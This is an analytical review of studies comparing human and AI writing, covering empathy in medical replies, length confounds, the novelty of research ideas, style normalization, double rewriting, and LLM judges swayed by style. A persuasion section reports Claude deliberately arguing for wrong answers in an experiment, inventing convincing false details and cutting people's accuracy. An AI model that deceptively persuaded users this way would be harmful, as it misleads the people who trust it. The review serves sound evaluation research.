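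Instructions may matter as much as time, and may account for part of the gap in empathy in Guo and colleagues' study. Their prompt told GPT-5.1 to be empathetic and non-judgmental, whereas they asked the clinicians to write as they normally would to a patient. By contrast, Kokita, Haruna and colleagues (2026), in *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, gave Japanese intensive-care doctors 15 questions from dying patients or their families, told them what information to cover, and asked them to write empathetically. Their prompt for GPT-5 also stressed empathy.

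Health professionals gave both the doctors' and the chatbot answers a median of 3.2 out of 5 for empathy. The main analysis found no significant difference in empathy ratings among either health professionals or lay readers, but with 45 raters and 15 questions, the study could have missed a modest one. When doctors revised drafts by GPT-5, the median for empathy rose to 4.3. Because these answers were drafted and then revised, the improvement may be due as much to the revision as to the model's draft.

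Doctors' answers are sometimes better than chatbots'. *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages* compared answers to messages from cancer patients. When the messages concerned medical decisions, a panel of patients judged 45% of the physicians' answers and 15% of the chatbot's mostly or fully complete. For general patient education, the answers didn't differ significantly in completeness or trustworthiness, and the physicians' were slightly more empathetic. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* found that physicians gave much better information than ChatGPT on difficult questions about drug therapy, but the questions came from health professionals, not patients.

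### Attempts to adjust for length

Two studies tried to bring the lengths closer and then examined length statistically, but neither set the same limit for the people and the model. Yong and colleagues told GPT-4 to stay within 250 words, or 350 for complex complaints, but the staff had averaged only 76. Guo and colleagues suggested 150 to 250 words to the clinicians, who averaged 73, and set no word limit for the model.

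In the complaints study, each additional word was associated with a 0.019-point increase in empathy across all replies. Over the 162-word gap, that amounts to about 3 points, most of the 4-point difference between the medians. This doesn't show that length caused the difference, because the data consist of short replies with low scores and long replies with high scores. A line fitted through these two clusters would slope upward even if length had no effect.

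Comparing replies from the same source is more informative. Longer replies by staff scored higher, while the length of GPT-4's replies made no significant difference. Yong and colleagues also estimated that length accounted for 0.68 to 0.77 points of the source's effect on appropriateness, quality and satisfaction, about a quarter of the 3-point gaps between the medians. They did not report an estimate for empathy.

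In the diabetes study, adding word count to the analysis gave no sign that length explained the model's lead in overall quality. Clinicians' longer answers scored lower for empathy, by about 0.24 points per additional 100 words. That contradicts *Empathy AI in healthcare*, which reports that longer answers received higher ratings for compassion, and it differs from the complaints study. If this finding is right, the model's lead in empathy is larger when both answers are long than when both are short.

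A simpler explanation is that the result reflects differences between the clinicians who wrote the answers. One of the six averaged 191 words and another only 40, and the analysis adjusted for differences between raters but not between clinicians. If the wordiest clinician also had a cool manner, length would appear to reduce empathy in the regression even if length itself had no effect.

The wordiest clinician's answers were close in length to the model's (191 words against 211), so comparing the two roughly controls for length. The model's answers still scored higher overall than this clinician's, as they did against each of the other five. This makes it less likely that length alone produced the model's lead. But the comparison uses only one person's 24 answers, and the raters, the same six clinicians, could usually tell which answers came from the model.

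The chatbots' lead in empathy remained in the studies that examined length, but it was small or absent where the human writers had an editor or were asked to show empathy. This suggests that the writers' circumstances explain a large part of the original gap. Length may still contribute, since a doctor with more time or fuller instructions will probably also write more.

### Restricting the comparison to shared lengths

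To restrict a comparison to the overlap in length, the researcher finds the range of lengths that both sources produced, usually ignoring the extremes so that one unusually long text can't stretch it, and drops every text outside that range. When the texts come in pairs, such as two answers to the same question, the researcher should drop both if either falls outside the range, or the two sides will cover different questions. The researcher should also report how many texts each source lost, because a result that holds for a twentieth of the doctors' answers may not apply to the rest.

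In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) examined 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference. A detection program had labelled 15,899 of them as fully AI-generated. People had written the rest, some with help from AI. The researchers measured how similar in meaning reviews of different papers were. The AI reviews were more alike, but they were also longer, at 507 words on average against 424, and length might affect the measure.

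Baumann and colleagues took the range of lengths between the 10th and 90th percentiles for each group. The two ranges overlapped from 261 to 672 words.

| Reviews compared | Similarity, AI | Similarity, other | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.486 | 0.467 | 0.29 |
| 261 to 672 words | 0.480 | 0.471 | 0.14 |

The effect persists after accounting for length, as Baumann and colleagues conclude, but it is only half as large. They also point out that length and similarity were only weakly correlated, at less than 0.13 in either direction. But the effect is weak too. With groups of equal size, a d of 0.29 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14, so a weak link with length could account for a good part of it.

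The paper doesn't report how many reviews were dropped, but each group must have lost at least a fifth of its reviews, or about 15,000 across both groups, because the shared range can't extend below either group's 10th percentile for length or above either group's 90th. The AI reviews may still cluster toward the upper end of that range, so the restriction doesn't guarantee equal lengths. Comparing reviews within narrow bands, say 50 words wide, and averaging the results would deal with that.

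A separate test used only the parts of each review that list weaknesses and questions. The gap grew to 0.35, which suggests that formulaic summaries did not cause it. But this test included reviews of all lengths, so length may again account for part of the gap.

The same rule might exclude all of the r/AskDocs data. It requires the doctors' 90th percentile for length to be above ChatGPT's 10th, and we know only that the doctors' 75th percentile was 62 words and ChatGPT's 25th was 168. Yong and colleagues tried a comparison of this kind with the hospital complaints. Only one of the 19 staff replies, at 195 words, was about as long as GPT-4's. They compared it with six GPT-4 replies of 181 to 212 words, and GPT-4 scored higher on all four measures (p < 0.001). The p-value is based on ratings from 188 people, so it is strong evidence that they liked this one reply less, but it doesn't show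 how other staff would have done with 195 words.

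## Research ideas written by experts and by a model

Researchers who collect new texts can match much more than length. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) tried to remove every difference except the ideas when they compared a model's research proposals with those of experts in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language.

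### A comparison built to match

All the proposals were about prompting, which means changing a language model's instructions to get better results. Si and colleagues defined seven topics, such as coding, mathematics and social bias. Forty-nine researchers each picked a topic and wrote one proposal within ten days for $300, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best. Each human proposal had an AI counterpart on the same topic.

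The experts and the model received the same instructions, worked example and template. The template had sections for a title, a problem, a motivation, a method, a step-by-step experiment plan, test cases and a fallback plan.

The AI proposals came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The system searched for related papers and generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct. It then ranked the distinct ideas in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. In another condition, Si chose the best AI ideas by hand, and the system had also chosen 17 of those 49.

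Writers who fill in the same template can still differ in tone, so Si and colleagues added style normalization, in which a language model rewrote every proposal in one style and layout. They allowed the model to change wording, punctuation and bullet points but told it to preserve the exact meaning.

In a small test of this step, experts who tried to tell AI proposals from human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Si also checked each human proposal and confirmed that the step had preserved its content.

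Seventy-nine researchers then wrote 298 reviews without knowing who or what had produced each proposal. They gave scores from 1 to 10.

| Average score | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas chosen by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

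The AI ideas' lead in novelty was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. On the review form, a novelty score of 5 meant an idea differed from existing work but not enough for a new paper, and a 6 meant it probably differed enough. The average AI idea scored between 5 and 6, and the average human idea scored just below 5. The small differences in feasibility and expected effectiveness were not significant.

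### Differences that remained

After normalization, the AI proposals were still longer, averaging 1,186 words against 902 for the human ones. Normalization was not intended to close this gap, because the rewriter had to keep every detail. Still, length seems unlikely to explain the main result. A longer plan should mostly make a proposal look more feasible and better worked out, but the AI proposals scored higher on novelty and not on feasibility, and reviewers often called them vague. The human proposals ranged from 444 to 1,704 words and the AI proposals from 706 to 1,745. These lengths overlap far more than those of the doctors' and ChatGPT's answers, so an analysis could be restricted to the range they share.

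A bigger difference is how each side produced its proposals. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that the AI system sampled and searched extensively, while each person contributed a single idea. Thirty-seven of the 49 people thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it at about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The result therefore compares the best of a large pool of AI ideas with fairly ordinary ideas from experts. This comparison may be what someone deciding whether to use such a system wants, since a model can easily generate thousands of ideas, but it doesn't show that a typical AI idea is more novel than a typical expert's.

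The 50% accuracy in the guessing test is reassuring, but it is weak evidence because a small test can miss a real difference. With 20 guesses, for example, a score of 50% is compatible with a true accuracy from 27% to 73%.

Shahriar, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2025), in *The Erosion of LLM Signatures*, ran a larger test with computer programs as judges. They extracted the research problem from each of 846 papers published before ChatGPT's release and had language models propose solutions. For each problem, the same model then summarized both the paper and the AI idea in three paragraphs. The best program, trained on examples, still told the summaries apart with an F1 score of 92%. (F1 combines the share of cases a program finds with the share of its findings that are correct, and guessing would score about 50% here.) After four further rounds of paraphrasing, the scores fell to between 50% and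 65%.

One shared rewrite can thus leave plenty of clues to authorship that a trained program can detect, though human reviewers may not notice them. Some of the clues may also belong to the ideas themselves. Words such as "hybrid" and "adaptive", which marked a summary as AI-generated, describe a method as much as a way of writing.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, found a large difference of this kind. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of a few earlier papers and compared the models' ideas with the one that human researchers had published. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas, depending on the model, started from a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Style normalization should not remove this difference, because it is part of what the comparison is about. However, a reviewer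 who recognizes the pattern could guess the source, and the guess could influence the score.

### When researchers carried out the ideas

Because a proposal can sound promising and still fail, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first study. Each researcher chose preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without learning its source. Nineteen worked on human ideas and 24 on AI ideas. Each spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the datasets but not the proposed method. Fifty-eight reviewers, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

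This design handles writing style differently from the first study. People wrote all the papers and were randomly assigned either an expert's idea or an AI's, so neither group should have had better writers, except by chance.

| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
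| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After execution, the scores of the AI ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures, and the ranking reversed on all four. The evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead is much stronger than the evidence that the human ideas were better. With each idea as one data point, the human lead after execution was not significant on any measure. With each review as one data point, it was significant for excitement, effectiveness and the overall score, but that analysis treats four or five reviews of the same paper as independent.

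Part of the fall is probably due to chance in which ideas researchers tested. AI ideas in the first study averaged about 5.5 for expected effectiveness, but the 24 that were later tested had averaged 6.0. The 19 tested human ideas had scored slightly below the human average. Reviewers of proposals agreed 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so some of those high and low scores were luck. A second round of reviews would have brought them closer to the average even without any experiments. This effect could explain at most about 0.8 points of the 1.8-point difference between the two drops in effectiveness. It explains almost nothing for novelty, because the tested ideas had scored close to average.

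We can't conclude from the drop that the AI proposals led the first round because of better presentation, since reviewers in that round read all the proposals in a single style. The second round also changed far more than the wording, because reviewers now had results, code and a full paper. A direct test of style would ask reviewers to score the same ideas in their original and their normalized wording, but Si and colleagues showed reviewers only the normalized versions.

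The follow-up does show that reviewers rating a proposal can miss problems that appear once someone carries it out. In the first study, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that a paper on an AI idea for reducing bias would deserve acceptance if the experiments succeeded, but admitted that the outcome was hard to predict. Once the ideas had been carried out, reviewers could see whether a method beat simpler ones. They also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that earlier reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

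Some AI proposals also included experiments that were too expensive. In one, native speakers of several languages were to judge a model's answers, and a reviewer praised this as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a model as the judge to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticized the lack of human evaluation. This happened with six AI ideas and no human ones. Leaving out those six did not change the main result.

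More recent models also seem weaker in substance than in presentation. For *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the scientific literature up to the end of 2025 and compared their proposals with papers researchers published in 2026. In a blind review by experts, the AI proposals trailed the human papers least in presentation and most in expected success. The human papers set a higher bar than in the 2024 study, since published papers have already survived testing and selection, while Si's experts wrote up untested ideas. The models also included cheaper versions such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the result may understate what the strongest models can do.

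### What can go wrong when a model rewrites the texts

Style normalization deals with tone, vocabulary and layout together, without anyone having to measure them, but the rewriting can introduce errors.

The rewriter may add or lose content. Si and colleagues instructed the rewriter to replace any older version of Claude with Claude 3.5 and any older version of Llama with Llama 3. This small change could make a proposal look more up to date than its writer had left it. Unintended changes can be larger. In an example from *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot had replied that it didn't know what the user meant by "task rabbit". The researchers asked GPT-4o to make the reply more positive and change nothing else, but the new version instead explained what the company TaskRabbit does.

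Checking by hand, as Si did, catches most such errors. It works best when the checkers don't know the source of a text and don't expect a particular result. Si ran the study, knew which proposals came from people, and had expected the AI ideas to do better. A second checker who didn't know the sources would have made the check stronger.

A rewriter may also change human text more than AI text. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, had four small open models rewrite 1,800 human texts, including news articles and stories. Each model also rewrote texts it had written itself from the same source material.

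| Change through rewriting | Human text | AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance (0 = no words changed) | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Similarity in meaning (1 = identical) | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Length, as a share of the original | 80% | 89% |

The human texts lost more of their wording and length than the AI texts did, and apparently more of their meaning. If Si and colleagues' rewriter had had the same effect, the average human proposal would have shrunk from 902 to 720 words and the average AI proposal from 1,186 to 1,052. The AI proposals would have gone from about a third longer than the human ones to almost 50% longer. A larger model with strict instructions to keep every detail would probably do better, but researchers can easily check this by measuring the changes separately for human and AI texts.

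The direction of the resulting error is hard to predict. The rewriter may help human writers by correcting their grammar and tidying their layout, or hurt them by removing a telling example or a precise technical term.

Finally, the common style is usually a model's own. Van Nuenen found that different models shift human writing in the same direction when they rewrite personal stories. Normalization with such a model therefore gives the human proposals a style that the AI proposals largely had already. The comparison then estimates a controlled direct effect with style held at "written like a model". The gap could differ if both sets of proposals were in a human style, just as the gap in the invented persuasion experiment depended on the chosen length. Researchers could test this by having human editors rewrite a sample from both sources and checking whether the gap stays the same.

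### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues developed a way to measure how strongly one attribute of a text, such as its length or how positive it is, affects its score from the reward models used in training. When a language model is asked to change only that attribute, it also corrects typos and smooths the prose, so the difference in score between the original and the rewrite includes the effect of those changes. Their method keeps the unwanted changes from distorting the comparison.

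Their method, called RATE, adds a second rewrite that restores the attribute. For a text that has the attribute to begin with, the two estimates are:

Single rewriting: score(original) − score(rewrite without the attribute)

Double rewriting: score(rewrite with the attribute restored) − score(rewrite without the attribute)

In double rewriting, both texts have gone through the rewriter, so both contain the kinds of changes it makes. The original is only a starting point, and the calculation doesn't use it.

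To test the method, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr".

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | no | no | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | yes | no | −5.6 |

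Single rewriting gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the reward model's score. Double rewriting gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, which is correct. The 2-point difference came entirely from the typos, which GPT-4o had corrected without being asked. Across the full set of reviews, single rewriting's error grew as Reber and colleagues added more typos, while double rewriting's estimate stayed close to zero.

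For several leading reward models, simply comparing long and short answers gave a much higher estimate of the preference for length than double rewriting did. Some of the apparent length bias in reward models may therefore come from other features that long answers share.

Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the change. If GPT-4o polished a text more when lengthening it than when shortening it, the extra polish would count as an effect of length. The second is that the side effects add the same amount to the score whether or not the text has the attribute. This would fail if, for example, good grammar helped long texts more than short ones. The rewriter must also be able to make the change sensibly. When the researchers asked for a more positive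 version of a neutral question about folding clothes, and then for a negative version of the result, the final version described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size".

Double rewriting could measure how much a particular surface feature, such as formality, contributed to the ratings. Researchers could have a model make each proposal more formal and then less formal again, and ask reviewers to score both rewrites. If formality made little difference to the scores, it could hardly explain a gap between the ratings of human and AI ideas. The method can't measure the effect of a text's source directly, because no instruction can turn a person's idea into one that a model had. Human scoring would also make it more expensive. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice and used programs to score them, whereas Si and colleagues' reviewers needed half an hour per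 proposal.

Si and colleagues applied the same principle when they normalized both the human and the model proposals, so the rewriter affected both sets. But these effects cancel out only if they are equal in size, and Perrone and Romano's measurements suggest that a rewriter can change human text more than model text.

### Style alone and model judges

Many systems that generate research ideas also use language models to pick the best ones. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether presentation alone affects such judges. They took 600 ideas from published papers and had a model rewrite each in several styles, such as wordier, more confident, or with more emphasis on novelty. They also produced a plain paraphrase as a control, so they too compared rewrites with rewrites.

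Four general-purpose judges shifted their scores by 0.57 points on average when only the style changed. The shift was largest for clarity, at 1.19 points, followed by feasibility, at 0.70. A change in the clarity score can be justified, since a wordy text may be harder to follow. The shift in feasibility scores is more worrying, because confident wording doesn't make an experiment easier to run.

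Ji and colleagues ignored the sign of each shift, so these averages don't show whether grander language raised or lowered a score. Any randomness in a judge's scoring also increases them. Changes in content may explain some of the shifts too. Human checkers found that 92.5% of a sample of rewrites kept the scientific substance, but only 87.5% of those in the most exaggerated style did.

Style had a moderate effect on which ideas were selected. When Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas, a change of style altered 4.6% of the top 5 and 15.9% of the top 30. A system that funds or tests only its highest-ranked ideas would therefore sometimes select different ideas because of the wording.

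The judges were also poor at recognizing substance. When one version of an idea had less detail or a logical flaw, they scored the better version higher only 50% of the time. Ties counted as failures, so that rate isn't quite the same as guessing. A sound idea in plain language beat one that lacked substance or had a flaw but was written persuasively 55% of the time.

Telling the judges to allow for style did not help, and the average shift due to style stayed at about 0.58 points. Ji and colleagues had more success with a separate model trained to describe a proposal's style to the judge before the judge scored it. The sound, plainly written idea then won 90% of the time, although the average shift only fell to 0.50 points.

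## Persuasion tested against ordinary people

In most of the comparisons so far, readers rated texts. Persuasion experiments can instead measure whether people do what the writer urges. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a quiz while a chat partner tried to steer their answers. Philipp Schoenegger was lead author of the paper's first version.

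### A quiz with an unreliable adviser

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,242 Americans online in February 2025 and randomly made 354 of them persuaders and the rest quiz takers. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The quiz had ten questions with two possible answers each. Some tested general knowledge, some paired the right answer with an invented one, and some asked for a forecast, such as whether Tesla's share price would be higher in two weeks.

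For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful". The persuader and quiz taker took turns sending at least two messages each, and had two to three minutes per question. Human persuaders and Claude received the same information, which was the correct answer or, for forecasts, the recent trend.

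Everyone earned £5 for about half an hour. The 50 most persuasive people and the most accurate quiz takers earned £10 more. The human persuaders therefore had a reason to try, but they were ordinary participants without training or preparation.

Compliance is the share of questions on which quiz takers chose the answer their persuader was arguing for.

| | Claude | Human persuaders | No persuader |
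|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, all questions | 67.5% | 59.9% | – |
| Compliance, arguing for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | – |
| Compliance, arguing for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | – |
| Correct answers, arguing for the right answer | 82.4% | 78.0% | 70.2% |
| Correct answers, arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% | 62.4% | 70.2% |

All three of Claude's leads in compliance were statistically significant. Compliance includes people who would have chosen the same answer anyway, so the comparison with people who worked alone is a better measure of influence. When arguing for wrong answers, Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 points and people lowered it by 7.8, about half as much. When arguing for right answers, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points and people by 7.8. (Compliance and accuracy don't match exactly because Liu and colleagues scored compliance on forecasts against the recent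 trend, and accuracy against what later happened.)

The evidence is stronger for deception than for honest persuasion. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis after removing 12 questions that more than 90% of solo quiz takers had answered correctly. Claude's lead when arguing for right answers shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer significant, while its lead when arguing for wrong answers stayed close to 10 points.

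Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz, from about 13 points on the first question, because compliance with Claude fell by about a point per question while compliance with people stayed level. Quiz takers who stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its advice less afterwards. Claude would therefore have looked more persuasive in a one-question quiz and less persuasive in a longer one.

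About 91% of quiz takers who chatted with Claude realized it was an AI, but this probably doesn't explain the result. Half of those with a human partner also thought they were talking to an AI, and those who thought so complied about as often as those who realized their partner was human. The comparison included too few people to rule out a modest difference.

In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, on 374 new quiz takers. They didn't recruit new human persuaders, so they compared DeepSeek with those from the earlier study on the two kinds of question that both studies used.

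| Compliance on shared questions | Claude | DeepSeek v3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 67.2% | 62.6% | 59.3% |
| Arguing for the right answer | 94.0% | 91.9% | 89.8% |
| Arguing for the wrong answer | 40.0% | 34.7% | 28.2% |

DeepSeek's lead over people was significant only when it argued for wrong answers. The two studies recruited participants separately, so some of the difference may come from the participants rather than the persuaders.

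### Five times as many words

Although people and models had the same time and took about the same number of turns, they wrote very different amounts.

| Average per question | Claude | DeepSeek v3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 70 | 51 | 14 |
| Turns | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Words per sentence | 10.9 | 9.2 | 5.4 |
| Difficult words | 17.6 | 13.5 | 2.4 |
| US school grade needed to read the text | 8.2 | 7.1 | 3.5 |

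Claude had already been prompted to be very concise, write casually, make occasional typos and adapt to its partner's tone, but it still wrote about 31 words per turn, compared with about 7 for people. A time limit restricts people much more than a model because people have to think and type. Length is therefore a mediator here, even though the design matched the conditions.

Many of Claude's extra words added content. When the question was which painting made Edvard Munch famous, a human persuader claimed to know Munch well and named *The Scream*. Claude described the distorted face and the orange sky, pointed out that the other painting didn't exist, and later added an auction price. Claude also gave more detail when it lied. When both had to deny that Darwin sailed on the *Beagle*, a human persuader invented a ship called the *Terrier*, while Claude named a real ship, the *Endeavour*,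 and offered a reason why people confuse the two ships. Cutting Claude's messages to seven words would remove most of this detail.

The difference in length also complicates another of the study's measures. Liu and colleagues had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, count repetitive turns of phrase in each conversation. It counted an average of 5.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.1 for people. The researchers argue that this gap is too large to be grader bias, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote about five times as much text, so it had more opportunities to repeat itself.

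### How mediation analysis divides the lead

Mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through a particular feature. In its usual form it combines two regressions. One estimates *a*, the effect of the source on the feature. The other predicts the outcome from the source and the feature together, and yields *b*, the change in the outcome that goes with one more unit of the feature when the source stays the same. The product of the two is the indirect effect, and whatever remains is the direct effect:

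total effect = direct effect + *a* × *b*

For word count, *a* was 622, the number of extra words Claude wrote compared with a person over the whole quiz. The estimate of *b* was about 0.0105, so 100 extra words went with roughly one more point of compliance. Multiplying *a* by *b* gives about 6.5 points. Claude's total lead was 8.8 points in this statistical model, compared with a raw lead of 7.6, so word count would account for about 74% of the 8.8 points.

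The estimate is very uncertain. Liu and colleagues used a bootstrap, which meant drawing 1,000 random samples from the original participants, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the estimate for each one. The middle 95% of the results ran from −0.02 to 12.20 points, a range that just includes zero. A conventional test, which assumes that the estimate follows a bell curve, gave p = 0.037. The two results fall on opposite sides of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but both are consistent with word count explaining almost none of the lead or all of it. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from *b*, whose standard error is about half as large as *b*.

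Liu and colleagues then added four features of wording: maximizers, which express the extreme of a scale ("completely", "totally"); boosters, which are weaker ("very"); hedges, which signal doubt ("maybe"); and how positive or negative the text sounded. They tested each feature alone and then entered all five into one model.

| Points of Claude's lead | Feature alone | All five together |
|---|---|---|
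| Through word count | 6.54 (−0.02 to 12.20) | 4.84 (−1.42 to 10.89) |
| Through maximizers | 1.53 (0.77 to 2.77) | 1.41 (0.72 to 2.69) |
| Through boosters | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Through hedges | −0.41 | −0.18 |
| Through emotional tone | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Direct effect | – | 1.73 |

In the combined model, only maximizers had a significant indirect effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that Claude's advantage may come from its willingness to make extremely confident claims, and that wordiness alone is not enough. The conclusion about wordiness is stronger than the results support. Word count still has the largest estimate in the combined model, more than three times that of maximizers. It isn't significant because its interval is so wide, and its drop from 6.54 to 4.84 is small compared with the standard error of 3.14.

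The direct effect of 1.73 points is also not significantly different from zero, but this doesn't rule out an advantage for Claude beyond these five features. With a standard error of 3.57, the direct effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −5 to 9 points, a range that includes Claude's entire lead.

### Why the analysis can't settle the cause

Liu and colleagues randomly assigned quiz takers to Claude or a person, so the total effect and the difference in length are both sound causal estimates. They didn't randomly assign length, so *b* is only a correlation. It could overstate the effect of length, because a human persuader who writes more may also know more or care more about the bonus. Similarly, an interested quiz taker may ask more questions, which draws out more text, and be more willing to take advice. But *b* could also understate the effect, because persuaders may write more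 when a quiz taker resists their advice.

Low word counts may also reflect persuaders who barely took part. The data contain 3,107 chats by human persuaders, but 354 people answering ten questions each could have produced 3,540. If some persuaders wrote nothing on some questions, *b* partly measures the benefit of taking part at all.

Another problem is that the human and Claude chats barely overlap in length. The standard error of *a* implies that their average word totals were almost four standard deviations apart. The regression therefore estimates *b* by comparing short human chats with slightly longer ones, and long Claude chats with even longer ones. It then applies that estimate across a gap of 622 words that contains few observations. Going from 7 to 15 words per turn might help much more than going from 31 to 39, but a single value of *b* gives every word the same effect.

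The lack of overlap also makes the direct effect very uncertain. Its standard error is more than twice that of the total lead, which is about 1.5 points. Adding more quiz takers would reduce both standard errors, but making the lengths overlap is a much cheaper solution.

The result for maximizers is more precise, but they are less plausible as a direct cause. Claude used about 0.15 more maximizers per 100 words than people did, which amounts to about one extra word in the roughly 700 it wrote over a full quiz. A single "totally" is unlikely to raise compliance by 1.4 points across ten questions. Persuaders who use such words probably sound more certain in other ways too, and quiz takers may respond to that. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may stand in for features they did not record. Their list has only eight words and leaves out "definitely", which Claude used repeatedly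 in the sample chats they published.

The DeepSeek results also count against a simple explanation based on confident wording, because DeepSeek used maximizers more often than Claude but was less persuasive. In the mediation model for DeepSeek, the five features together account for a gain of 3.2 points in compliance, and everything else accounts for a loss of 4.6 points. This split deserves little weight, because the total effect in the model is slightly below zero, while DeepSeek's average compliance was actually 3 points above the human figure.

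A better test would vary length directly, for example by limiting Claude to seven words per turn in a random half of the chats. Hackenburg and colleagues later restricted the length and speed of AI replies in their experiment with debaters.

These problems make it unclear why Claude was more persuasive, but they don't change the fact that it was. A company or regulator worried about chatbots misleading people in live conversation needs the total effect, which was 10 points when Claude argued for wrong answers, since Claude's ability to write five times as much in the same time is part of that risk. The figure would be a poor guide to how Claude compares with a human scammer who pastes in prepared messages, because the scammer wouldn't have to type them.

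### OpenAI's comparison with Reddit replies

AI companies have used weaker comparisons of this kind in their risk assessments. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety report for its model o1, describes a test based on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with 4 million members. People post opinions there, for example that guests should take off their shoes by default, and others try to change their minds. The original poster awards a "delta" to replies that succeed.

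OpenAI collected posts and persuasive human replies to them, and had its models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators read a post with one reply and rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5, giving 3,000 ratings in total. OpenAI then calculated the probability that a randomly chosen AI reply had a higher rating than a randomly chosen human one, and called this the model's percentile among humans.

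GPT-4o, o1 and two related models scored about 80% to 90%. OpenAI treated results above 95% as clearly superhuman and rated o1's persuasion risk "medium".

People and models answered posts from the same forum, so their topics matched. The human replies were already known to be persuasive, which made the comparison fairly demanding. But OpenAI gives no word counts and describes no length limit, common layout or adjustment for differences in either. If the models' replies were longer and tidier than the Reddit users' replies, that may explain some of the models' advantage. Reddit users were also writing to one particular person, but outside evaluators judged both their replies and the models'. The evaluators rated how persuasive each reply seemed, and OpenAI did not measure whether it changed their minds.

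The scoring adds a smaller uncertainty because OpenAI doesn't explain how it counted ties, which will be common on a five-point scale. If it counted them as losses for the model, the percentile understates the model's advantage.

Correcting for length would help show whether the models had better arguments, but it wouldn't necessarily improve the estimate of risk, since a campaign could use whatever length worked best. Length could even be a disadvantage outside the test, because social media users can scroll past a long reply that an evaluator has to read. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card*, from February 2025, notes that people running mass persuasion campaigns would probably prefer models that are "cheaper, faster, and less verbose". A useful test would therefore show people the messages in a realistic setting and measure what they later believe or do.

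OpenAI repeated the test for its *o3-mini System Card* and for deep research, with the same 80% to 90% result both times. In the deep research report, OpenAI said it was reconsidering its approach because real campaigns also depend on personalization, distribution and repeated exposure.

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the risks the company tracks before releasing a model. The company said persuasion didn't fit its criteria for severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would instead rely on usage rules, such as restrictions on political campaigning, and investigate misuse. Some critics quoted by Fortune (2025) objected. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* includes harmful manipulation among its risk tiers.

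### An average across seven studies

The quiz and the Reddit test both favored AI models, but the wider evidence up to early 2025 was mixed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the first version of the quiz study. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

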